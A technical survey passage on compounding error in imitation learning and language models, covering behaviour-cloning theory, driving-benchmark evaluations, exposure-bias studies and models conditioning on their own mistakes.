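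The recordings contain enough information to avoid this. Rohatgi and colleagues adapt the $\rho$-estimator, a statistical method that compares candidates by the probabilities they assign to whole runs and caps how much any one run can count. In the example, it would favour Model A. It keeps $C$ constant at every horizon, but using it requires finding the candidate that does best against its strongest rival, which is impractical for large networks.

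More practical changes help less. If the expert is a model whose probabilities are available, mixing those probabilities into the loss prevents infinite penalties and, with a cross-validation step, reduces $C$ to roughly $T$. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, methods that add up a separate loss for each token cannot do substantially better. Their proof uses a separate set of policies for each step and a best candidate whose error is only $2^{-T}$, so the result may apply to few practical cases.

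A second proof covers all efficient algorithms for simple models that learn only how to weight a fixed set of features. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, none of these algorithms can make $C$ constant, or even reduce it to a power of $\ln T$. A larger ratio, such as $\sqrt T$, remains possible. For a vocabulary of two tokens, learning blocks of $K$ tokens at a time reduces the ratio to about $T/K$, but the computing time rises steeply with $K$.

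Experiments also suggest that misspecification is a more fundamental cause of compounding error than a shortage of data. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) trained policies to copy experts in tasks where the learner could see only part of the situation. Errors grew strongly with the horizon under behaviour cloning and less under DAgger, which collects expert corrections. Earlier work had found little growth in similar tasks when the learner could match its expert.

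### Experts that make mistakes

Misspecification cannot explain every case, because training on a student model's own output often works better than training on recordings even when student and teacher have the same architecture. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, propose that the teacher's mistakes are the cause. In their theory, the expert takes its intended action with probability $1-\eta$ and a random one otherwise, and the learner's goal is to match the intended behaviour.

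With $\eta=0.2$, only about one recorded run in 1,000 gets through 31 steps without a mistake. Good examples of the later steps are therefore rare, and in the worst case the number of recordings needed grows exponentially with the horizon. A learner that acts for itself can stay on the intended path and ask the expert what to do at each point. Most of the expert's answers are still right, and the number of runs needed grows only polynomially.

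Sriraman and colleagues tested this with small transformers that added 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out the intermediate results. The teacher got each token wrong with probability 0.2, and after its first error every later token was random. Students trained on recordings of the teacher's output learned nothing. Students that wrote their own most probable tokens and learned from the teacher's suggestion at each position reached perfect accuracy. When the teacher made no errors, students learned fastest from recordings, as Foster and colleagues' theory predicts. The noisy teacher was an extreme case because it never recovered from an error.

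A second test used school mathematics problems and a student with about a quarter of the teacher's parameters. This time, all the methods that trained on the student's own output beat training on recordings, even without added noise. The student probably could not represent the teacher fully, so this result also fits the misspecification explanation.

### Exponential growth with continuous actions

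A learner never matches the driver's steering angle exactly, so it disagrees at every step, even when its average error is small. This makes $\epsilon=1$ and $\rho=1$, and neither the quadratic bound nor Foster and colleagues' proof then gives a useful guarantee.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show how badly cloning can fail even under favourable conditions. In their setting, the expert acts smoothly and predictably. The system is stable both under the expert's control and with the controls left alone, so the effect of any disturbance fades exponentially. The learner's policy depends only on the current state and changes smoothly with it, and any random noise in its actions is the same in every state. An ordinary network trained with squared error is a learner of this kind.

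For some tasks of this kind, the error in a rollout of $T$ steps is at least on the order of $1.05^T$ times the error on recordings, until it reaches a fixed ceiling. That factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

The proof uses two systems that look the same in the recordings. Let $x$ be a deviation from the intended path, $y$ a second quantity that varies during normal operation, and $u$ and $v$ the two controls. With one choice of the paper's constants, the next values are:

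| | Next $x$ | Next $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 | $1.4x+0.6y+u$ | $-0.6x+0.2y+v$ |
| System 2 | $-0.9x+0.6y+u$ | $0.2y+v$ |

In every recording, $x$ starts at 0 and the expert keeps it there by setting $u=-0.6y$ and $v=0$. The recordings are therefore not enough to tell which system produced them. Close to the path, a smooth policy that copies this behaviour has the form $u=ax-0.6y$, where the data do not determine $a$. Once $x$ is nonzero, each step multiplies it by $1.4+a$ in System 1 and by $a-0.9$ in System 2.

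The deviation shrinks in System 1 only if $a$ lies between −2.4 and −0.4, and in System 2 only if it lies between −0.1 and 1.9. No value of $a$ shrinks it in both. The best compromise, $a=-0.25$, makes the deviation grow by 15% per step in either system, so a deviation of one millimetre grows to more than a metre in 50 steps.

Leaving the controls alone would be safe in both systems. In System 1, a deviation in $x$ changes $y$, and $y$ then pushes $x$ back. But the learner has to copy the term $-0.6y$ to match the recordings of the expert on the path, and this term cancels the push that naturally protects the system against leaving the path.

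In the full construction, the learner cannot avoid some first deviation, because elsewhere the expert's action follows a complicated curve that a finite number of examples cannot determine. The result holds for every training method that uses only recordings, including offline reinforcement learning. But it assumes that the learner does not know the system's dynamics, since a learner that knew which system it was in could choose a suitable $a$.

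In a simulation of such a task, Simchowitz and colleagues found that a network's error on held-out recordings fell during training while its performance in rollouts got worse. Random control inputs did better than every learned policy. This is a worst case, however. Walker2d also has continuous actions, but the error of cloned policies there did not grow with the horizon.

### Chunks, diffusion policies and varied data

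Each condition in the proof suggests a way to avoid compounding error. *Why Continuous Behavioral Cloning Fails Exponentially* notes that roboticists found several of these before the theory existed. One is *action chunking*, in which a policy predicts several actions from one observation and carries them out before observing again. During a chunk, the policy cannot react wrongly to its own deviation, and a stable system reduces the deviation by itself. In the simulation, chunks of four or eight actions lowered the error further than predicting one action at a time.

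Another is a *diffusion policy*, which starts from random noise and gradually turns it into an action. Its randomness can differ from state to state, so it can keep two opposite corrections available. In a simplified, one-dimensional version of the problem, a policy picks one of two corrections at random. The right one removes the deviation, and the wrong one makes it larger. After ten steps, only one run in 1,024 is still off the path, although that run is far off it.

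Neither method works in every case. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system is unstable when left alone, errors grow exponentially in the worst case for any policy trained only on recordings.

The third way to limit compounding error is to change the data. If the expert's recorded states spread in all directions around the path, the recordings show how to respond to deviations. In the example, a few recordings with $x\neq0$ would be enough to determine $a$. Under suitable smoothness conditions, the rollout error of ordinary behaviour cloning then grows at most linearly with the horizon, even if the system is unstable without the expert. Experts can produce such data by adding noise to their actions, as a later section describes.

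Action chunking may also succeed in robotics for other reasons. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes a common explanation, that a robot that makes fewer decisions has a shorter effective horizon. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, using 90 simulated robot tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. They ran a policy trained to predict 20 actions at once with a delay, so that it chose a new action at every step but based it on an older observation. The delayed policy did at least as well as chunking, even though it made more decisions.

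Lazzati and colleagues conclude that acting on older observations already reduces compounding error and suits human demonstrations, whose actions were easiest to predict from the robot's camera image ten steps earlier. They found that a chunking policy also benefits from learning to predict each action from several different delays, which works like combining several models. Choosing the delay at random performed as well as chunking in simulation and on real robots.

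### Which conditions hold for driving and text

| Condition | Text | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| The learner can match an action exactly | yes, because actions are tokens | not if steering is continuous |
| One network acts at every step | yes | usually |
| Some setting of the weights reproduces the expert | unlikely for human authors, possible for a teacher model of the same architecture | unlikely for human drivers |
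| The expert always acts the same way in the same situation | not human authors | only some control programs |

Language models thus meet two of Foster and colleagues' main conditions, and the exponential result for continuous actions does not apply to them. The remaining risks are limited capacity and mistakes in the training text. Larger models should reduce the first risk because they can imitate the expert more closely, but even a model that fits its data perfectly reproduces the mistakes in it.

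Driving policies with continuous outputs, such as Kieto's, come closer to meeting the conditions of the exponential result. But the worst case is less likely because engineers know a car's dynamics well, unlike the learner in the two-system argument, and because Kieto's recordings included some small corrections. Action chunks offer less protection in lane keeping than in a stable system. If a car points slightly to the left and the wheel stays straight, the car moves further from the centre of the lane until someone steers back.

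Some driving models output tokens instead of continuous values. A model that chooses among 256 steering values between −1 and 1 can match a recorded token exactly. If the expert was a control program that used the same 256 values, Foster and colleagues' result can apply. But a human driver turns the wheel freely, so rounding changes each command by up to 0.004. Simchowitz and colleagues note that such rounding errors can compound exponentially. At 15% growth per step, a deviation of 0.004 reaches 1 after about 40 steps, or two seconds at Kieto's rate of 20 decisions a second. Using 65,536 steering values would delay this by only another 40 steps.

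Tokens have one advantage over a single predicted angle. The model gives a probability to every steering value, so it can represent both a left and a right correction, as a diffusion policy can. But if no recording shows a car off its path, the training loss doesn't depend on the probabilities the model gives the two corrections in that situation.

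## Measuring drift in driving and in generated text

A policy's error on held-out recordings, like its training loss, does not measure how it handles situations caused by its own mistakes, so engineers test driving policies in two ways. An *open-loop test* presents recorded situations and compares the policy's output with what the expert did. In a *closed-loop test*, the policy's own actions take effect, usually in a simulator, and the score depends on how the drive goes.

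Suppose one driving policy errs by 10 cm at each step, alternately to the left and to the right, and another errs by 5 cm, always to the left. Neither policy corrects earlier errors. In an open-loop test, the second policy looks twice as accurate because every prediction starts from the expert's position. In a closed-loop test, the first policy stays within 10 cm of the intended line, while the second is a metre away after 20 steps.

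The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes that open-loop tests cannot measure accumulating errors or the ability to recover. But drift is only one reason why open-loop and closed-loop scores disagree. A second survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), adds that open-loop scores often penalise a manoeuvre that differs from the expert's but is just as good, and that recorded traffic does not react to the policy. Closed-loop results also depend on the simulator and on the controller that turns a planned path into steering, so a policy that does well on recordings and badly in simulation has not necessarily drifted.

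### The NoCrash benchmark

Codevilla, Santana and colleagues built NoCrash, a closed-loop benchmark in the CARLA driving simulator, for *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019). The year before, Codevilla and other colleagues had found that policies with good results on recordings do not necessarily drive well. They had also found that absolute error tracked driving performance more closely than squared error, so the 2019 team trained on absolute error.

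The policy learned from ten hours of driving by a program with exact information about the simulated world. An episode counted as a success if the car reached its destination in time without a serious collision.

| Traffic | Training town and weather | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 90% |
| Regular | 83% | 56% |
| Dense | 42% | 24% |

The cloned policy failed mostly when it had to react to other cars and pedestrians. It completed nearly all its trips on empty roads, so gradual drift out of the lane was not its main problem.

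A driving policy can get stuck through its own actions without leaving its lane. When a recorded car waits at a red light, almost every frame shows a stationary car and a driver who does not accelerate. A policy trained on these frames can learn that a stationary car should stay where it is. Once the policy has stopped the car, the zero speed is part of its next input, so it predicts no acceleration and the car remains stopped. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem. An open-loop test would hardly detect it. If a recorded wait lasts 300 frames and the driver pulls away in the last one, a policy that never pulls away agrees with the driver in 299 of them.

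Codevilla and colleagues compared policies trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and in most conditions the best results came from 10 hours. The share of episodes that failed through inertia rose with the amount of data, since the additional hours contained more of the same common situations. Success rates in dense traffic also varied by up to 42% between training runs that differed only in their random seed. In one pair of such runs, one policy often hit other vehicles and the other tended to stop for no reason.

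### Open-loop error and driving in newer planners

Most newer systems output a planned path for the next few seconds instead of a steering command, and the usual open-loop metric is the average distance between the planned and recorded positions. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares this distance with closed-loop results on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short simulated routes. Bench2Drive's driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each infraction. A route counts as a success only if the car completes it without an infraction.

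| Planner | Error on recordings (m) | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.73 | 37.7 | 10% |
| Hydra-MDP | 0.82 | 52.8 | 31% |
| VAD | 0.91 | 39.4 | 10% |
| Hydra-NeXt | 0.92 | 65.9 | 48% |
| ThinkTwice | 0.95 | 39.9 | 28% |
| DriveAdapter | 1.01 | 42.9 | 31% |
| TCP | 1.70 | 23.6 | 8% |

If lower error on recordings reliably meant better driving, the rank correlation between error and driving score would be close to −1. Wang, Jiang and colleagues report −0.36, although the figures in the table give about −0.14. With only seven planners, neither value differs significantly from zero, and a moderate relationship can't be ruled out. But the table does show that the planner with the lowest error can be among the worst drivers.

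The benchmark *DriveE2E* (2025) produced a similar mismatch with the roles reversed. VAD had the lowest error on recordings, but UniAD drove best, with a success rate of 47%. A later section describes how versions of Waymo's ChauffeurNet also ranked differently in the two kinds of test.

Part of the explanation is that recorded driving is easy to predict. Wang, Jiang and colleagues describe a result by Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), who matched the best open-loop scores on the nuScenes recordings with a small network that received only the car's own speed and acceleration. A car usually continues roughly as it was moving, so extrapolating its motion gives a low error, but a planner that only extrapolates cannot stop for a pedestrian.

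Open-loop scores are still somewhat informative. In *DriveE2E*, the planner with the highest error on recordings also drove the worst. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo (2025) found that, within one family of models, more data and computing power lowered open-loop loss, and closed-loop failures fell predictably with it. Wang, Jiang and colleagues point out that this relationship does not hold between different designs.

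The NAVSIM benchmark improves open-loop evaluation by checking a four-second plan for collisions, departures from the road and progress along the route, instead of measuring its distance from the human's path. Across eight planners, its overall score has a rank correlation of 0.90 with the Bench2Drive driving score. The progress score alone has a correlation of 0.83, and the collision-avoidance score only 0.45, partly because nearly all the planners avoid collisions in this test.

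However, four seconds is too short to show how small errors build up. In an example from Wang, Jiang and colleagues, a planner that drives slightly too slowly loses about 2% of its progress score in NAVSIM. Over a whole route, the same slowness can make it miss a green light, fall behind schedule and run out of time. They suggest that this buildup may be one cause of the remaining mismatch, but their data cannot confirm this.

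Error on recordings and collision rate can change independently, and retraining a single model gives stronger evidence of this than comparing different designs. *CriticalScenes* (2026) reports on planners retrained on artificially generated dangerous scenes and then tested on separate near-accident situations. UniAD's error on recordings improved greatly, but its collision rate fell only from 66.7% to 65.2%. SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 52.7% to 28.2%, while its error on recordings rose. As *LaWanle* (2026) notes, staged near-accidents are harder than everyday driving, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary trips.

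*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) reports that VAD still had 117 collisions on Bench2Drive's 220 routes, or 8.19 per kilometre. The best planners that Wang, Jiang and colleagues list complete about 70% of the routes without an infraction, under a somewhat more lenient scoring protocol than the one in the table. Some of these planners use more than behaviour cloning, so 70% is closer to an upper limit for cloned policies than to a typical result.

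### What perplexity leaves out

The standard open-loop test for a language model is *perplexity*. The model receives held-out human text, and at each position the test records the probability it gave to the true next token. For $N$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln\pi(w_t\mid w_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 1 would mean that the model gave every correct token a probability of 1. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a perplexity of 37.5 on the Wikipedia articles in WikiText-103, so its average uncertainty is about that of an even choice among 37 or 38 tokens.

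Perplexity is the exponential of the teacher-forcing loss per token, so every prediction it measures starts from a true prefix. The label-copying classifier from an earlier section would have an almost perfect perplexity, even though it turns one slip into a long run of errors.

Schmidt also notes that perplexity depends only on the probability a model gives to held-out text, which is a tiny sample of the sentences people could write. Two models can have equal perplexity even if one puts its remaining probability on sensible new sentences and the other puts it on "I don't know. I don't know. I don't know." The difference is obvious when the models generate text.

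### Evidence that errors accumulate in text

Arora and colleagues set out to measure how much worse a model does on its own prefixes. For the first $l$ tokens, let $R_l$ be the total log-ratio loss on the model's own prefixes, and let $\epsilon_l$ be its average loss per token on true prefixes. If errors did not accumulate, the total would be $l\epsilon_l$. The excess error is the percentage by which the real total exceeds this:

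$$\text{excess error}=\frac{R_l-l\,\epsilon_l}{l\,\epsilon_l}\times100\%$$

For example, a model with a loss of 0.5 per token on true prefixes would have a total loss of 50 over 100 tokens if errors did not accumulate. If its actual total is 80, the excess error is 60%.

The formula requires the expert's probabilities, which nobody knows for human writers, so Arora and colleagues used a reference model instead, a copy of GPT-2 with extra training on WikiText-103. They then gave the smallest version of GPT-2 the first 50 tokens of each of 20,000 WikiText passages and had it continue the passage to a maximum length of 512 tokens.

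The excess error grew almost in proportion to length. Arora and colleagues describe the resulting growth in total error as near-quadratic, in line with Ross and Bagnell's bound, but the total is far below the worst case. The 61% excess they report for greedy decoding makes the total only 1.6 times what it would be without accumulation, whereas the bound would allow a factor of several hundred. If the excess grows in proportion to length and reaches 61% at 512 tokens, doubling the text from 256 to 512 tokens multiplies the total by about 2.5, compared with 2 for linear growth and 4 for quadratic growth.

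Perplexity did not reflect this accumulation of error. Across different lengths, log perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with the loss on true prefixes, which had to be high because the two differ only by a constant. Its correlation with the loss per token on the model's own prefixes was 0.40.

The excess also depended on the decoding method, the rule that turns the model's probabilities into a choice of token. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable token. *Beam search* keeps several candidate texts and picks the one with the highest overall probability. *Sampling* draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes unlikely tokens more likely, while top-k and top-p sampling exclude the least likely ones.

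| Decoding method | Excess error | Repetition of four-token phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 61% | 0.90 |
| Beam search, 5 candidates | 70% | 0.81 |
| Plain sampling | 39% | 0.19 |
| Sampling, temperature 1.2 | 25% | 0.16 |
| Top-k sampling, k = 100 | 35% | 0.17 |
| Top-p sampling, p = 0.94 | 49% | 0.22 |
| Human text | – | 0.03 |

In one greedy continuation, GPT-2 wrote that a naval blockade was broken on 23 December by the British and the Americans, then repeated the sentence until the text ended. Sampling at temperature 1.2 avoided the loop but produced an invented "Battle of Camp Amish", so text with a low excess error can still be false.

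Arora and colleagues conclude that exposure bias contributes to repetitive text. All the decoding methods use the same model, with the same loss on true prefixes, so the differences must arise during generation. But greedy decoding can lead to unusual prefixes even if the model itself makes no errors. If writers choose "mat" 51% of the time and "floor" 49% of the time, a model that matches those probabilities exactly will always choose "mat" under greedy decoding. Hundreds of such choices can produce text that no person would write, and the model must then continue from it.

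### Evidence that models recover

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, reasoned that if a model's own prefixes make its output worse, replacing them with human text should make its next sentences much better. They trained a 16-layer transformer on WikiText-103 and gave it a 20-word opening, followed by 20 to 60 more words from either the original article or the model itself. The model then wrote another 20 words by plain sampling.

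Automatic scores, which mostly measure overlap with real text, improved by at most about 1% when the prefix was human-written. People who rated the continuations from 0 to 5 also found little difference. With 60-word prefixes, the average quality rating was 3.61 after human text and 3.59 after the model's own. Ratings for consistency with the preceding text differed by 3% to 4%, and He and colleagues note that a weaker prefix would itself lower this rating. None of these gaps clearly widened as the prefix grew, and the automatic tests gave similar results with prefixes of up to 100 words.

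The model could also return to normal text after a badly corrupted prefix. When He and colleagues shuffled the words of a human-written prefix, quality fell by 6% to 10%, but the drop shrank as the model wrote more. They call this *self-recovery* and suggest that it may keep errors from accumulating.

They also argue that training makes a large effect unlikely, because a model tends to generate the openings that were common in its training text and has had the most practice continuing those. To build an example with severe exposure bias, they had to invent a model that often produces one opening but continues another better. This reasoning works for short, familiar phrases, but over hundreds of words nearly every prefix is new, and practice with its first few words may not help.

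### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the different lengths of text the two studies measured. If the excess under plain sampling rises steadily to the 39% that Arora and colleagues found, it is only about 5% after 60 tokens and 8% after 100. That is still more than He and colleagues found, but a few percentage points would be hard to detect in their ratings.

The decoding methods explain another part. The experiments by He and colleagues mainly used plain sampling, because methods that exclude unlikely words might hide exposure bias. They also tested top-k sampling, with similar results, but not greedy decoding, where Arora and colleagues found much more error accumulation. Decoding cannot be the whole explanation, though, because there was still an excess of 39% with plain sampling.

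The two metrics also differ in their sensitivity to rare but severe errors. Suppose the reference gives a word a probability of 0.5, and the model's probability for it falls from 0.001 to 0.0001. The word's contribution to the log-ratio loss rises from 3.1 to 4.3. One of He and colleagues' measures compares the probabilities directly, and its gap barely changes, from 0.499 to 0.4999. A reader of a 20-word continuation may not notice a difference.

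The choice of reference model may affect the measured error most. Arora and colleagues' reference model was trained on human text, so after the tenth repetition of a sentence about a blockade, the reference is as far from its training data as the tested model is, and its probabilities are a poor guide to what an author would write. The tested model also lacked the reference's extra training on Wikipedia articles, so some of the measured error reflects a difference in subject and style.

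He and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment. They generated a training set with their 16-layer model and trained a 4-layer model on it, which made the larger model the true expert for any prefix, however strange. The smaller model's next-word probabilities were only 1% to 3% further from the expert's on prefixes it had generated itself than on prefixes the expert had generated, again without an upward trend. *DistillLens* (2026) combines the two approaches by applying Arora and colleagues' measure to a student model with its teacher as the reference.

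For short passages produced by sampling, He and colleagues' result is more convincing because it holds with both human ratings and an exact reference. It does not rule out compounding error in texts of several hundred tokens. Arora and colleagues' evidence suggests that such error does occur, especially with greedy decoding, but the size of the effect is uncertain because their reference is imperfect.

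### Generalisation and translation

Schmidt's view that exposure bias is a failure to generalise could also explain these results. Many remedies mix altered or generated text into the training prefixes. Schmidt notes that these methods also raised the probability that models gave to held-out human text, as better generalisation would. An improvement after such training is therefore weak evidence that exposure bias caused the original errors.

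Schmidt expects a model's own past words to matter less in translation, where the source sentence continues to guide the output. Wang and Sennrich (2020) studied translation under *domain shift*, when a system translates a different kind of text from the kind it learned on. *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?* (2026) lists their study among the analyses that tie exposure bias to domain shift and to hallucination, which in translation means fluent output with little basis in the source. This link would fit Schmidt's reasoning, since an unfamiliar source sentence may guide the model less and leave it more dependent on its own past words. Arora and colleagues object that Wang and Sennrich's study did not establish the link to exposure bias directly.

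### Measurements on current language models

The models in all these text experiments are small and old by current standards. Arora and colleagues tested a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, and the main model in the study by He and colleagues was trained on about 50 million words in most tests. Newer studies often use tasks in which a rule determines the right next step after any prefix, so they don't need a reference model. A later section covers drift in software agents.

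*Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on games of rock-paper-scissors in which a player followed a simple rule, such as copying the opponent's last move. The models read the record of a game and continued it for 1,000 rounds. In a separate test with true histories, the reasoning version of DeepSeek V4 Flash chose the right next move 93% of the time, GPT-5 83% and GPT-5-mini 54%.

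In their own continuations, the stronger models followed the rule slightly less well over the early rounds and then levelled off, while the weaker ones stayed roughly flat. This pattern is closer to He and colleagues' result than to a steady accumulation of errors. Errors have little chance to build up in this task, though, because the right move depends only on the previous round. When the next symbol depended on the last eight, most models did much worse, even when the prompt stated the rule. That test did not compare true histories with self-generated ones, so it does not show how much of the decline came from drift.

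In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each task had a long answer with only one correct version, such as the product of two matrices or the complement of a DNA sequence, in which A becomes T and C becomes G. The models were more accurate early in an answer than later. When 15% of the earlier items were wrong, only about half of the following ones were right.

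This pattern alone does not prove that early errors cause later ones, because a hard problem leads to mistakes at both the start and the end. The scoring can also exaggerate how much errors accumulate, because it compares items by position. If a model leaves out one letter of a DNA sequence, every later letter is in the wrong place and may count as an error.

Amit and colleagues therefore changed the earlier part of the models' DNA answers and had them regenerate a later letter. Each letter of the answer depends only on the matching letter in the question, so the correct letter stayed the same. Adding errors to the earlier text made the regenerated letter less likely to be right, and correcting errors made it more likely to be right, but by less. Accuracy over the whole answer so far mattered about twice as much as accuracy over the last ten letters.

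With the share of earlier errors held constant, accuracy still fell as the answer grew longer, but 95% of that decline came within the first 67 items. Accuracy losses after that point therefore depended mainly on how many mistakes the models had already made.

*Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) describes a measurement closer to Arora and colleagues' for models that learn from a teacher. It compares a student's total divergence from its teacher on true prefixes with the total on prefixes the student generated itself, using 1,000 examples with answers of more than 100 tokens. The gap between the totals widens with length, but this alone does not show that errors compound, because the gap would also widen if the student did worse on its own prefixes by the same small amount at every token. The gap would have to grow faster than the number of tokens to show that earlier errors make later ones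 worse.

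## When a model conditions on its own mistakes

When Amit and colleagues inserted errors into the earlier part of a model's DNA answer, later letters became less accurate, even though each correct letter depended only on the question. The errors changed only the text the model read, whereas a steering error moves the car, so the policy then has to drive from an unfamiliar position.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, distinguish two ways one action can affect the next. An action can change the state of the world, as when a car moves closer to the kerb. It can also become part of the policy's input, as when a driving policy receives a record of its recent commands. A mistaken command in that record can mislead the policy even if the driving situation is ordinary.

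### The copycat problem

Drivers seldom change their actions from one frame to the next. Suppose a driver switches between accelerating and braking once every 100 frames. A policy that ignores the road and repeats the previous action agrees with the driver in 99% of frames. In a rollout, however, the previous action is the policy's own, so once it brakes it never stops braking. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. A policy that receives no record of its actions can also have this problem, because a few consecutive camera images show whether the car has been braking.

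The inertia problem that Codevilla and colleagues found works the same way, except that the policy relies on the car's speed instead of its previous action. If a cloned policy has stopped for a pedestrian who then leaves the road, the view ahead is as ordinary as any in the recordings and a person who took over could drive off, but the car stays stopped because its speed is zero.

The driving system *TransFuser* (2022) uses a hand-written rule to escape this state. If the car has not moved for 55 seconds, which is longer than a normal wait at a red light, the controller sets a target speed of 4 metres per second for 1.5 seconds. A safety check cancels the move if the laser scanner detects anything just in front of the car.

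de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, treat such failures as mistakes about cause and effect. In their main example, the camera image includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy can predict the recordings well by braking when the light is on, but on the road the light comes on only after the policy has braked. Covering the dashboard takes information away from the policy and makes it drive better.

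Another experiment, in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, compared two policies of the same design, one of which also received the car's recent path as input. The policy with the extra input predicted held-out driving better, with an error of 0.834 against 0.989. But it drove about half as far, needed more than twice as many interventions and had almost twice as many collisions, though collision counts varied widely.

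Spencer and colleagues dispute the causal diagnosis because the policy in these experiments can observe everything that influenced the expert. With unlimited data from every kind of situation, behaviour cloning would therefore learn the right rule. They attribute the failures to limited data or misspecification, which leave errors concentrated at the worst moments. In the 100-frame example, the copying policy errs only when the driver changes action. They agree, however, that cloning could fail even with unlimited data if something the policy cannot observe influenced the expert.

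Compounding error, or exposure bias in language models, still has no general solution. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that each instance of the problem has so far needed its own fix or costly expert queries, and that nobody has shown that a fix for one instance works on another.

### A model's own words as evidence

Language models predict text that is affected by the kind of hidden influence Spencer and colleagues set aside. Writers know things that their text does not state, such as their purpose and how well they understand the subject. A model that predicts their next words has to infer these things from the words so far. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) argue that this inference goes wrong once the model has produced some of those words itself.

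In a simple example, one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. It then predicts a prize with certainty, because the opened box contained one in every recording. This certainty is unjustified because the model's random choice, unlike the expert's, is not evidence of where the prize is.

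The same argument applies to a conversation in which a user writes $x_1$, the model writes $x_2$ and the user writes $x_3$. Let $\theta$ stand for whatever the model does not know about the author it imitates. Ordinary prediction treats all three words as the author's:

$$P(\theta\mid x_1,x_2,x_3)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\,P(x_1\mid\theta)\,P(x_2\mid\theta,x_1)\,P(x_3\mid\theta,x_1,x_2)$$

The correct calculation leaves out the factor $P(x_2\mid\theta,x_1)$, because the model generated $x_2$ without access to $\theta$. It keeps the last factor, because the user's reply to the model's word is still evidence about $\theta$.

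Suppose that careful authors make an error in 1% of steps and careless authors in 20%, and that the prompt makes a careful author 90% likely. The probability of an error at the next step is then $0.9\times0.01+0.1\times0.2=0.029$. If the model makes an error and counts it as the author's, the probability that the author is careless becomes

$$P(\text{careless}\mid\text{error})=\frac{0.1\times0.2}{0.1\times0.2+0.9\times0.01}\approx0.69$$

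| | Probability of a careless author | Probability of an error at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Before any error | 10% | 2.9% |
| After one error, counted as evidence | 69% | 14.1% |
| After two errors in a row, counted as evidence | 98% | 19.6% |
| After one error, not counted | 10% | 2.9% |

One error makes the next almost five times as likely, and it takes about 14 correct steps in a row to cancel the effect. The effect depends on how much other information the model has about the author. If the prompt made a careful author 99.9% likely, one error would raise the probability of the next only from 1.0% to 1.4%. Ortega and colleagues likewise expect little harm when the rest of the input reveals most of what the author knew.

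The update does not raise the average number of errors if the model's probabilities exactly match those of human authors. Over 100 steps, a tenth of such a model's texts would contain about 20 errors each and the rest about one, so the average would be 2.9, the same as for the authors. The average rises when the model makes errors for some other reason, such as being unable to do a sum in one step. A careful author would have got the sum right, but the mistake still shifts the model's predictions towards those of a careless author.

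Ortega and colleagues simulated a similar case with five slot machines. The best one paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert chose the best machine in 60% of rounds and each of the others in 10%. An imitator that counted its own choices as evidence ended up mostly choosing a wrong machine in two of three runs. An imitator that learned only from the payouts ended up mostly choosing the best machine in all three. The three runs are only an illustration of how an imitator can lock itself into an arbitrary first choice.

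Unlike ordinary covariate shift, this problem persists even with a better model. Ortega and colleagues point out that expert corrections help less if the learner can already predict the expert's actions exactly. But when information is hidden from the learner, the bias remains no matter how powerful the model is or how many recordings it has.

### Why a wrong prefix can look ordinary

When a car is half outside its lane, its camera produces images that are rare in the training recordings. A detector for unusual images could flag them, and adding recordings of cars returning to their lanes would fill the gap in the data. A language model's prefix, however, may contain a mistake without looking unusual. If the model has written 47 for a running total that should be 57, only checking the arithmetic reveals the error.

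Human text also contains many mistakes followed by more mistakes, as in poor homework and confused forum answers. A model that continues such a text with another mistake may be predicting it well. More text of this kind would only teach the model to imitate careless authors more precisely. Text in which an author notices a mistake and corrects it would be more useful.

The stopped car's problem is more like that of a language model continuing from a wrong prefix than that of a car outside its lane. The stopped car's surroundings are familiar and the policy is able to take the right action, but a trace of an earlier decision makes the wrong action more likely. Unfamiliar input and a misleading trace can also occur together. When GPT-2 repeated its sentence about a naval blockade, the prefix became unlike anything a person would write, and each repetition was also evidence of an author who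 repeats things.

### The running-sum experiments

Sinha and colleagues measured how a model's own mistakes affect its later answers in a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt lists five-letter words, each with an integer from −99 to 99. At each turn the user names a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the correct answers are 88 and then 57. An answer counts as correct if it adds the right number to the model's previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early mistake doesn't by itself make later answers count as wrong.

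Five of the seven models in the main test were almost always right at the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell, whereas in the constant-error formula it stays the same.
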